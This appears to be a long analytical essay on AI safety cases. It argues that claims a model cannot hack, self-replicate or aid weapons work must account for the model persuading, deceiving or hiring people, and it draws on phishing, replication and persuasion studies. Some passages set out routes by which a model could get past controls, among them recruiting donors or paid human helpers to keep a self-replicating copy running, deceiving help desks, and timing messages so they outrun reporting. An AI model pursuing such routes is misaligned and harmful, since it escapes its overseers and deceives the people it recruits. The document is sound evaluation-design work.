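In the invented example, sending 200 such messages would raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds to about 2.7%, even if the model had only one try at the remaining three steps. So a developer who reports that 98% of people ignored its model's messages has not shown that the model can't get in.

Showing that an AI's messages can't get someone to comply would be very expensive. If the AI messages 200 people, each person's chance of complying has to be below about 0.026% for the chance that at least one complies to stay below 5%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test about 11,700 people and have none of them comply.

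Technical attacks also benefit from repetition. A model that completes a cyber range in three of ten attempts has about a 97% chance of completing it at least once in ten more, if its true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent. But testers can reset the range after each failure, while a failed attack on a real server may alert its owner. An attacker who tries again also faces the same software, but may find the next employee more tired or more trusting than the last.

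### Where independence fails

Recipients warn one another. Suppose the model writes to one employee at a time, 2% comply, 10% report the message, and the first report ends the campaign. The chance that someone complies before anyone reports it is then

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 17%

however long the list of recipients is. This is the same calculation as for a developer who withdraws a model at the first attempt it catches, and it is a good argument for teaching staff to report suspicious messages. It is less helpful if the model sends all 200 messages in the same minute, or sends each one to a different company. The chance then rises back towards 98%, because the report comes too late or goes to the wrong people.

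Employees of one company also share training and email filters. In the extreme case, everyone would comply at 2% of companies and nobody at the others. Writing to 200 people at one company would then succeed only 2% of the time, so the attacker would be much more likely to succeed by writing to one person at each of 200 companies.

The technical steps aren't independent either, and assuming that they are can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose half of companies are careless and half are careful, and the model completes each step 50% of the time at the careless ones and 10% at the careful ones. The average for each step is still 30%, but the chance of completing all five is

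(0.5^5 + 0.1^5) ÷ 2 = 1.56%

This is more than six times the original figure, even before the attacker has deceived any employee. If the attacker can tell which companies are careless, the chance doubles again to about 3.1%. Developers should therefore measure the whole chain wherever they can instead of multiplying the results of separate tests.

### What phishing trials have measured

The best-known comparison with human experts is now mostly of historical interest. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent simulated phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. The click rate was 54% for emails that AI produced without human help, 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. With only about 25 people per group, the true gap between AI and the experts could be more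 than 25 percentage points in either direction. The results are much stronger evidence that both outperformed ordinary phishing.

Two studies from 2026 measured opinions rather than clicks. One of them, *Engineered Persuasion*, collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written spear-phishing messages, and participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases. The most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the least personalised. People filling in a questionnaire risk nothing by saying they would click, so the 36.9% is a poor guide to what they would do at work.

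In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated AI-written emails, and another rated examples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. The AI-written emails scored somewhat higher for realism (4.17 against 3.77), and those that seemed more personal tended to raise less suspicion. These results don't show how the AI-written emails compare with a skilled attacker's best work.

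The effect of personalisation matters for the reduction argument because personalising messages takes human attackers time. They have to research each target, so they can write a few careful messages or many careless ones, while a model could write 200 careful ones. To measure this uplift, a trial would need to give human attackers and the model the same number of hours and count how many people each deceives, because comparing single emails ignores the difference in volume.

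### What the breach reports show

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) found a "human element" in 62% of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Not all of these breaches began with deception. The security company DomainTools reproduces a breakdown of the previous year's figure that includes credential abuse (32%), social actions such as phishing (23%), errors (14%) and contact with malware (7%). Some breaches involved more than one of these.

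The figures on how attackers first got in are more useful:

| First way in | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% |
| Abusing stolen credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting | 6% |

Pretexting means inventing a situation to get someone to hand over information or access, often by phone. Pretexting and phishing together account for 22% of breaches. A developer who tests only for software flaws covers the most common way in but leaves out these two, which together are about 70% as common.

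Deception is a common way in, though the ranking of entry methods depends on whose cases the researchers count. Palmer (2026), in *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks*, reports that phishing was the most common entry method in the incidents handled by Cisco Talos, another security team. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* adds that pretexting was a new category this year, which partly explains why credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%.

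A developer who tests only email may also underestimate the danger. Verizon found that phishing simulations by voice call or text message had a median success rate 40% higher than those by email, although it had data on only 35 campaigns that didn't use email. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that criminal groups such as Lapsus$ and Shiny Hunters often use phone calls. Developers should therefore also run phone tests on any model that can speak.

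Breach reports, like the history of terrorist recruitment, record successes, so they can't show how many of the attackers' phone calls fail or how much an AI model would add to what criminals already do.

They do show that an attacker doesn't need every skill. Brokers sell stolen credentials to ransomware gangs, which can then concentrate on moving through the victim's network. A model that was good only at deceiving employees could do the broker's job, even though it would fail every technical test. The gang would bring the technical skill and come to the model willingly, so the model wouldn't have to recruit experts.

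### Help desks and locked doors

In September 2023, intruders broke into the network of the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly after phoning its IT help desk. The company estimated the cost at about $100 million. The case shows how costly a successful deception can be, but because the callers were people, it is little evidence of whether a model could carry one out. It also suggests that developers should test whether a model can deceive a help desk, because part of a help desk's job is to help strangers who are locked out.

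Physical entry is harder to connect to a model's abilities. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée and colleagues (2015) had 31 people visit 118 employees in their offices and ask for their keys. Among employees who had not been warned about social engineering, 62.5% handed them over, compared with 37.0% of those who had been warned. The success rate was high, but the visitors came in person, and an office is presumably much easier to enter than a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens.

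For a physical intrusion, a model would have to phone ahead or hire someone to visit the site, perhaps through RentAHuman. A cyber range can't measure whether it could do either. If a safety case relies on a locked door, the developer would need to run a penetration test at a site whose owner has agreed to it. The model would instruct a professional tester, and the developer should compare the result with what the same tester achieves alone.

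### Adding people to the range

An easy first check is to give the model whatever a deceived employee could provide. The testers could offer it a login at the start, a password reset halfway through and an approval whenever the system requires one. If the model still fails, the developer has good evidence that deception wouldn't make the attack succeed, and doesn't have to measure how persuasive the model is. Sometimes this check will give the model too much help. If one employee can send the secret file by herself, for example, offering the model her help completes the attack.

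The developer then needs people to staff the simulated company. It could hire volunteers to do this for a month, if they consent to receiving deceptive messages at times they can't predict. Some would work on the help desk, and others would be authorized to approve payments or logins. The model could contact any of them. A human team would attack the same company for comparison, and the testers would record how often the model and the human team each got in and how soon someone reported it. Afterwards, the testers would need to tell the volunteers which messages were part of the test.

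Volunteers who expect deception will probably be more careful than ordinary employees, so a low success rate against them could understate the risk. The developer can estimate how much this matters by running an ordinary phishing simulation on the volunteers and comparing their results with those at real companies.

If the model fails when the range includes people, the developer can fairly include social engineering in its cyber inability claim, but only for break-ins. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Arup said its internal systems had not been compromised. The fraudsters didn't need to break into anything, because the employee already had the authority to make the payments. A claim about intrusion would not cover that fraud or the chemist, who can make the nerve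 agent without anyone breaking into a network.

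## Repeating the resource-limited tests with human help

Any inability test can be repeated with resources that a persuaded person could give the model, such as a deceived employee's login. The original test fixes the model's budget, accounts, tools and time limit, and nearly always gives it no helpers. If the model fails, the developer learns that it can't do the task under those limits. It might succeed with extra resources from someone it has persuaded.

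The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this use of persuasion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, social manipulation is useful for "escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging desired courses of action". Two of the other superpowers, hacking and economic productivity, would let an AI steal or earn money. A developer who tests only those two could miss an AI's ability to persuade people to hand money over. Bostrom was writing about systems far better than people at these things, but getting money by persuasion doesn't require superhuman ability, since ordinary fraudsters do it every day.

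### What the replication tests hold fixed

Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself onto new machines and keeps the copies running without human help, depends heavily on resources. It is one of the three threats in Clymer and colleagues' table. METR uses the term "rogue replication" for a model's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and to prevent anyone from shutting those resources down.

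In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, and the agents completed only the easiest. They had a cloud provider account for some tasks, and an email account and a debit card for one. The overseers gave no help with the tasks and generally intercepted messages to real people. In one run, the agent met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, which most people could have solved for the agent in seconds. An overseer ended the browsing session, and the agent never finished the task.

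Kinniment and colleagues' definition doesn't require a model to steal its own weights, because they wanted the test to remain useful if someone had already leaked them. The same reasoning supports granting the model money, accounts and hardware, since a persuaded person could provide any of these.

### The steps at which models failed

AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines. AISI ran the 20 evaluations in a sealed environment, simulating outside services where possible. It intended the results to support inability claims, reasoning that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself.

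The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. This measure is lenient, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would reach 50% if the attempts were independent. The best model scored above 50% on the hardest versions of nine evaluations.

All the models failed the "know your customer" check, which financial companies use to confirm who someone is. They had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. AISI concluded that models would struggle to get into the traditional financial system "without human enablers". A helper could also assist with several of the other steps:

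| Step | How the models did | What a helper could do |
|---|---|---|
| Passing an identity check | Failed completely | Open the account in her own name |
| Buying computing power | Did well | Pay the bill |
| Copying onto new machines | Struggled | Install the software |
| Keeping the copies running | Struggled | Host a machine and restart it |
| Getting weights past realistic defences | Struggled | Copy them, if she has access |

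AISI's inference depends on every task being necessary, which is true only for a model that works alone. If a supporter opens the account, the model never has to pass the identity check.

The other gaps are harder for a helper to close. Anyone can turn a computer back on, but setting up a large model on several machines takes some technical skill. Few people have access to a leading developer's weights, though a helper wouldn't need to steal weights that a developer has published for download.

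RepliBench also includes a little persuasion, and the models had some success getting simulated people to give them money. A developer can fairly say these tests cover part of the persuasion route. But simulated people aren't spending their own money, and someone who would donate $20 might still refuse to open a bank account for a stranger.

### Newer results

The models improved quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and keeping access. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world.

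When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it judged rogue replication very unlikely in the following six months if OpenAI's models kept improving at the usual rate. That period ended in spring 2026, so a developer can't cite the judgement for a late-2026 model. METR's later estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also exceeded its worst-case projection for April, a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes. This doesn't show that METR was wrong, because the projection didn't cover Anthropic's models and METR thought that even a horizon just below 20 hours would be too short for rogue replication.

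METR also based its judgement on how hard it is to avoid the police and fraud-prevention teams, and it did not assess the model's persuasive abilities. A fraud-prevention team would probably find it harder to spot an account that a real customer had opened for the model than one opened with a forged identity.

Two papers give different impressions of how close self-replication is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says current agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, but it cites AISI's work from 2025 for this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents, though the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. A model could get both by persuading someone with access to a data centre to help.

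Definitions can exclude cases where humans help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working copy "without human supervision". A model that copied itself under a supporter's supervision would not meet this definition, even though the copy would be just as complete and functional.

### Closing a funding gap with donations

Suppose a developer estimates that a copy of its model would cost $20,000 a month to run and could earn $3,000 a month from online work. The developer concludes that the model can't sustain itself, and with those resources the conclusion is sound. The number of supporters who could close the gap is

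(running costs − earnings) ÷ monthly gift = ($20,000 − $3,000) ÷ $100 = 170

If 170 people each gave $100 a month, the copy could keep running without getting better at anything. The supporters might not know what they were paying for, because the model could pose as a charity or a person in trouble.

Finding supporters also costs money. Suppose one in 1,000 people the model talks to agrees to give, each conversation uses 10 cents of computing, and a tenth of supporters stop giving each month. Recruiting one supporter then costs $100, and replacing those who stop costs $10 a month per supporter, which leaves $90 of each $100 gift. Recruiting the 189 supporters the model needs costs about $18,900 up front.

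If only one person in 10,000 agrees, the model must spend $100 a month per current supporter to replace those who leave. That uses up all the donations, so the model can't cover its other costs however many supporters it has. The claim that the model can't sustain itself therefore depends on how persuasive the model is. The developer could estimate this from experiments in which models ask people for donations.

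These figures assume equal gifts, but real gifts vary widely, and one rich supporter could pay the whole $17,000. A model that depends on 189 people for its income is easier to investigate than one that earns its own money, because any of them might tell the police.

### Hiring people instead of persuading them

A model can also pay for help. RentAHuman, the marketplace that Mehta and Deshkumar studied, launched in February 2026. An agent can use a software connection to browse workers by location and skill, choose one, send instructions and release the payment when the job is done (Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*). The jobs include collecting parcels that require identification, signing documents on paper and setting up hardware in offices. These jobs are similar to the steps at which models failed RepliBench.

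People still post most of the jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analyzed 779 listings. Of these, 676 were labeled "human" and 72 named an agent or bot, though no one can verify the labels from the public data. An artist who wanted to try the site recently offered $70 for someone to stand in Budapest for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job".

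Some agents do seem to have hired people for practical reasons. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that noticed the beer was running low at a convention it was helping to run and paid someone to deliver more. But soon after the launch, only 81 agents were posting jobs, while more than 160,000 people had signed up for work, according to Financial Express.

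The site pays workers in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value (The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*). AISI found that models handle cryptocurrency well, so a model without a bank account might be able to hire someone and then ask them to open one. This is a much bigger request than holding a sign, so most workers would probably refuse or charge a lot more, and the site could remove the listing.

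Hiring needs money, so a developer can limit it by limiting the budget. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median of $25 a worker, so the model in the example could buy 120 small jobs a month with its $3,000, but it would have nothing left for computing. Persuasion may not need a budget, because a supporter can work for free and may also bring money. Testing a model with a wallet and access to RentAHuman therefore tests hiring, but the developer still needs evidence about persuasion.

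### How to repeat a test

For each inability test in the safety case, the developer can follow four steps:

1. **List what the test holds fixed.** This includes money, computing power, time, accounts, tools, information and contact with people.
2. **Ask which of these a person could supply.** The answer should name the kind of person, such as a cloud customer for an account or a laboratory manager for equipment.
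3. **Run the test again with the resource granted.** A tester plays the helper and does what the model asks.
4. **Record where the result changes.** The record should give the amount of help as well as the kind.

The developer can save time by granting all five resources on the list at once. If the model fails even then, the developer can usually skip the other 31 combinations. If it succeeds, the testers can take the resources away one at a time to see which ones it needed. They should also try removing pairs, because a model that could use either a donated server or donated money would still succeed after losing one of them.

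The helper in step 3 should follow the model's instructions and offer no ideas of her own. Otherwise a skilled tester might solve the problem for the model, and the developer would be measuring the tester's ability. Recruited experts supply skill, so their help needs to be tested separately.

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on a family of open models, is a partial precedent. Google gave three models ten replication challenges and measured how much information, in bits, an expert would have to provide for each model to solve them all. None of the models completed a challenge alone, but Gemma 2 needed 12,462 bits of help and the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 11,046. But a signature or a payment contains very little information and could matter more than a page of technical advice, so a developer should also count the dollars, hours and accounts that people provide.

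### How much help to grant

A developer may object that no model could pass this check. With enough money and engineers to help it, even a model from 2023 could run on thousands of machines. If testers assume unlimited money and help, every inability claim fails, and they can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

The objection is right about unlimited help, so the developer has to set a limit and defend it. Nobody seems to have published a rule for setting one. The developer could reasonably start by finding the smallest amount of help that changes the result, then compare it with what the model could realistically obtain. In the example, that smallest amount is $17,000 a month, not counting the cost of finding supporters.

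Suppose experiments suggest that the model could raise at most $2,000 a month. The developer might grant it $10,000 to allow for better prompts, fine-tuning and an unusually generous donor. If the model still can't keep itself running, the claim holds up to that limit. The developer should state the limit and the evidence for it in the safety case, and repeat the test when running costs fall or the model becomes more persuasive.

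Testing an older model with the same help is also useful. But even if the older model also keeps itself running on $17,000 a month, the new one could still add danger. The older model may have been safe only because it could never have persuaded anyone to give it the money.

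## Testing persuasion directly

If no other claim covers the persuasion route, a developer can try to show that its model isn't persuasive enough to matter. In terms of N × a × s, the developer would be claiming that the model barely raises a, the chance that a person attempts the act. Dassanayake and colleagues proposed in 2025 that manipulation should have its own inability claim. A developer could also cite several large experiments on AI persuasion, but the acts in those experiments required little sacrifice, whereas the chemist could go to prison for making a nerve agent.

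### What researchers can ask people to do

| Outcome | What it costs the person | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | Almost nothing | Yes, with a questionnaire |
| Signature | Her name on a cause | Yes, with a real petition |
| Money | Usually a small sum | Yes, often with money the researchers provide |
| Broken rule | Her job or reputation | Only if they stage the rule |
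| Serious crime | Her freedom, and perhaps other people's lives | No |

The order is only rough, since some people would sooner give away £20 than sign a petition their employer dislikes.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers explain that they can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they measured small acts that only seemed to have a cost. Some participants believed they were giving part of their bonus to a civic non-profit, which the researchers had invented. Afterwards, all participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says Google is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held beliefs.

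Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s came closer to the last row. He got many volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Although the shocks were fake, the volunteers were distressed, and an ethics committee would probably reject the same experiment today.

### AI against debate champions

The best evidence on opinions comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

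| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. No individual human did better than the AI's average.

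The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, similarly found that the amount of factual material in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or how well it tailored its message to the person.

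Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

A developer could cap the length of its model's replies, but that would be a safeguard rather than an inability, and the AI with capped replies was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Someone could also fine-tune a model to persuade, which is partly why Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts.

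### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

This is somewhat reassuring about recruitment, since Asahara needed years to turn an interest in yoga into a weapons programme. But the participants had only one short conversation on each topic, and a recruiter would keep talking to them. The study didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. The effect also doesn't need to last if the act takes only an afternoon.

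### Signatures and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, went beyond opinions and tested whether AI can persuade people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

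The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the AI against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's lead was smaller in the number of donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more. For most catastrophic acts, the share of people who act at all matters more, because a chemist who is only partly persuaded to make a nerve agent hasn't made one. The effect also seems to fade, since about four and a half months later neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on a new donation.

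Even so, a developer of a leading model can hardly claim that its model is weak at persuasion in general. The models in these experiments came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and they beat professional persuaders. Most of them needed only a suitable prompt.

Testing opinions is inexpensive, but the petition study gives a developer little reason to infer from the results what people would do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate link (the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55),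 but a developer who relies on a link has to show that it exists.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Counting how often a model uses manipulative tactics is different from measuring whether they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports both for Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and food supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and a list of manipulative tactics to use. Another talked to a model with a hidden goal but no list, and a third read one-sided information cards.

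In the policy conversations, the model with the list used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model without it. Yet the two were often about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacks on an outside group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

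The results also varied by topic and country. In the investment task, where participants could stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen, the model changed both opinions and decisions about money. In the policy task it had a clear effect on opinions and petitions but not on donations, and in the supplement task it had a clear effect only on opinions. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure. A British test about tax policy would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model could persuade an Indian investor, and even weaker evidence of how well it could persuade a chemist.

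Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found the same problem with counting tactics in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*. They ranked six models in each of six settings by how often the models manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another.

*CogManip* (2026) gives a little support to the argument that general ability would reveal a dangerous persuader. An AI judge scored 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, and four of the five models with the best general ratings also had the four highest manipulation scores. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had the second-best general rating. However, the manipulation scores measure what models tend to do, and a model that seldom manipulates may be very good at it when asked.

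### What Google's model reports say

Google DeepMind concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model had not reached the company's manipulation threshold. It based this on a study of 610 people recruited online, of whom 421 talked to a model that was trying to persuade them and 189 read flashcards.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective, and its results were not close to Google's alert threshold. Google gives no figure for that threshold alongside the results, so a reviewer can't tell how far below it the model scored.

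The comparison is also easy to misread. Comparing the model with flashcards tests whether talking to it has more effect than reading, but a safety case needs a comparison with a human recruiter. As with the Boston laboratory trial, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two models are equally persuasive.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) has no manipulation result of its own and relies on results from an earlier model. Google argues that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none of the critical levels and that the newer model adds nothing important to 3.1 Pro's dangerous abilities. This is reasonable if the newer model is no more persuasive, but the card gives only general reasons, and only hacking got extra testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

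### Average effects and the rare person who complies

All the experiments above report averages, but persuading experts to help with an attack depends on very unusual people. A model could have no effect on 9,999 chemists and convince the last one to make a nerve agent. The average effect would be 0.01 percentage points, far too small for any of these studies to detect. Even a study with 6,923 participants would have about a 50% chance of including no one that rare, so putting an upper limit on the rate directly would take far more people than any of these studies had. Researchers also couldn't ask participants to commit the crime.

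Conversely, a model might move average opinion on housing policy by 13 points but never get anyone to commit a crime.

An assumption about how willingness varies would connect the two, but the answer depends heavily on which assumption is used. Suppose willingness to help with an attack follows a bell curve and one person in a million is already willing enough to act. In the second experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, support for the petitions shifted by 0.15 standard deviations. If a model shifted everyone's willingness by that much, the share of people willing enough to act would roughly double. A shift of half a standard deviation would multiply the share by about ten, the same increase as in the earlier example of the persuaded chemists.

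Nobody knows whether willingness to kill follows a bell curve that far from the middle, or whether people at that extreme respond to a chatbot as the average person does. They might be much harder to persuade, or they might already be looking for encouragement.

Persuasion without AI shows how few people can act on a message. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the rumour that 5G masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America in 2020. Nearly everyone who heard the rumour must have left the masts alone, so a survey of its average effect on opinion would have been very little help in predicting the number of attacks.

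### How a sceptic uses the gap

A sceptic can fairly say that every positive result comes from low-stakes tests. People gave away £1 that the researchers had just given them, and participants were paid for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the models are persuasive but argues that turning persuasiveness into real-world influence may be harder. A 14.7-pence lead over some canvassers is not evidence that a model could persuade someone to poison people.

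The petition study gives the sceptic a better argument than the size of the bonus does. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who did. If that pattern holds for more demanding acts, a model is good at getting sympathisers to act but much worse with opponents. That would limit its use in recruiting chemists for a mass poisoning, since very few of them sympathise with the aim.

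People can also ignore a chatbot. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults made a choice about a personal dilemma and then read an AI's response. When the AI challenged their reasoning, their confidence did not fall significantly. But they read only one response, and it was not part of a conversation designed to change their minds.

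### How a worried reader uses it

Ethics rules forbid experiments on the highest-stakes persuasion, so nobody has seen models fail at it. A developer can't treat the lack of an experiment as evidence that a model would have failed. Missing evidence weakens an inability claim, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

She also answers the point about sympathisers. Most chemists would sympathise with protecting people from poison gas, which is what Tsuchiya said he thought he was doing. If a model told a chemist the same story, it would be trying to get a supporter to act, and the petition study suggests models are good at that.

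The experiments may also test the wrong kind of persuasion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people wrongly picture a persuasive AI as a salesman instead of a trusted assistant. Its author thinks such an AI could convince most people of something slightly crazy, but doubts it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

There is now some evidence on whether AI assistants can persuade specialists. In an Anthropic experiment that the news site Obozrevatel (2026) reported on 1 November, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss secretly decided which option their AI agent would favour. When the agent opposed an analyst's initial view, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. Most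 of them used the agent's arguments, but only 15% said so.

This shows that expertise offers little protection against persuasion when the question is technical and both answers are reasonable. It doesn't show that an analyst would falsify the result. The agents also had less influence on the final recommendation, where the analysts had their own calculations to rely on. But to get an expert's help with something harmful, a model might need only to persuade them to make a series of such choices, each of which looks defensible.

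Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not help either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may well argue harder about a crime.

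### Testing a broken rule

A developer can narrow the gap by testing the fourth row of the scale. The experiment in which visitors talked office workers into handing over their keys was close to such a test, but the persuaders were people. A similar test with a model could use an invented company. The developer would hire 900 people to enter data for two weeks, under a contract that forbids them to send records to outsiders. The records would be fictitious. An independent ethics committee would approve the study beforehand, and participants would agree in advance that it might deceive them.

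A third of the participants would have an AI assistant that tries to persuade them to hand over a record. Another third would have a skilled human colleague online with the same aim, and the rest would have an assistant that only helps with the work. Some participants would believe they could lose a £5 bonus for breaking the rule, others a £50 bonus, and others the rest of the job. The researchers would pay everyone in full at the end, whatever they had done. The developer should fine-tune a version of the model to persuade and use that version in the test.

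The useful result is how the gap between the AI and the human colleague changes as the stakes rise. If the AI gets twice as many records as the human when £5 is at stake but no more when a job is at risk, the sceptic has reason to think that the AI's advantage is limited to low-stakes acts. If its lead stays the same, the developer has no good reason to assume that it would vanish when the request is for a nerve agent.

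## Rewriting the safety case: a worked example

A developer that can't test persuasion at the highest stakes must still address it in its safety case. Suppose a developer plans to offer a mid-sized chat assistant for one year to anyone with a free account, running it only on its own servers. The model fails expert-level tests of biology, hacking and replication, so it must be weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which would pass the hacking tests. For each harm on its list, the developer accepts at most 0.001 expected successes a year. Over a one-year release, that roughly matches the 0.1% chance of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit.

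The developer then adds that anyone the model persuades would still need expertise the model can't supply, so the three test results cover persuasion too.

### Reviewing the claims

The reviewers take each claim and ask what it assumes about people. All the results below are invented.

| Claim | What it assumes about people | Check | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model can't help cause an epidemic | Nobody with the skill is willing | Use experienced microbiologists instead of novices | They succeed 5% of the time, with or without the model | Keep the claim for novices and rely on safeguards for experts |
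| 2. The model can't break into a well-defended network | No employee helps | Grant a login, a password reset and an approval | The model still fails | Add the new result to the claim |
| 3. The model can't keep a copy of itself running | Nobody gives it money, accounts or machines | Grant $4,000 a month, a cloud account and a helper | The copy keeps running | Narrow the claim to a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers |
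| 4. Claims 1 to 3 cover persuasion | The model makes nobody more willing | Look for a way to fail all three tests and still cause harm | A persuaded microbiologist | Replace it with a separate persuasion claim |
| 5. The list of harms is complete | No harm comes from many unskilled people acting together | Compare the list with past cases | No bank run, blackout or drop in vaccination on the list | Add one harm of each kind |

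The hacking claim holds up best because the reviewers gave the model what a deceived employee could plausibly provide, and it still failed. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how good the model is at deceiving employees.

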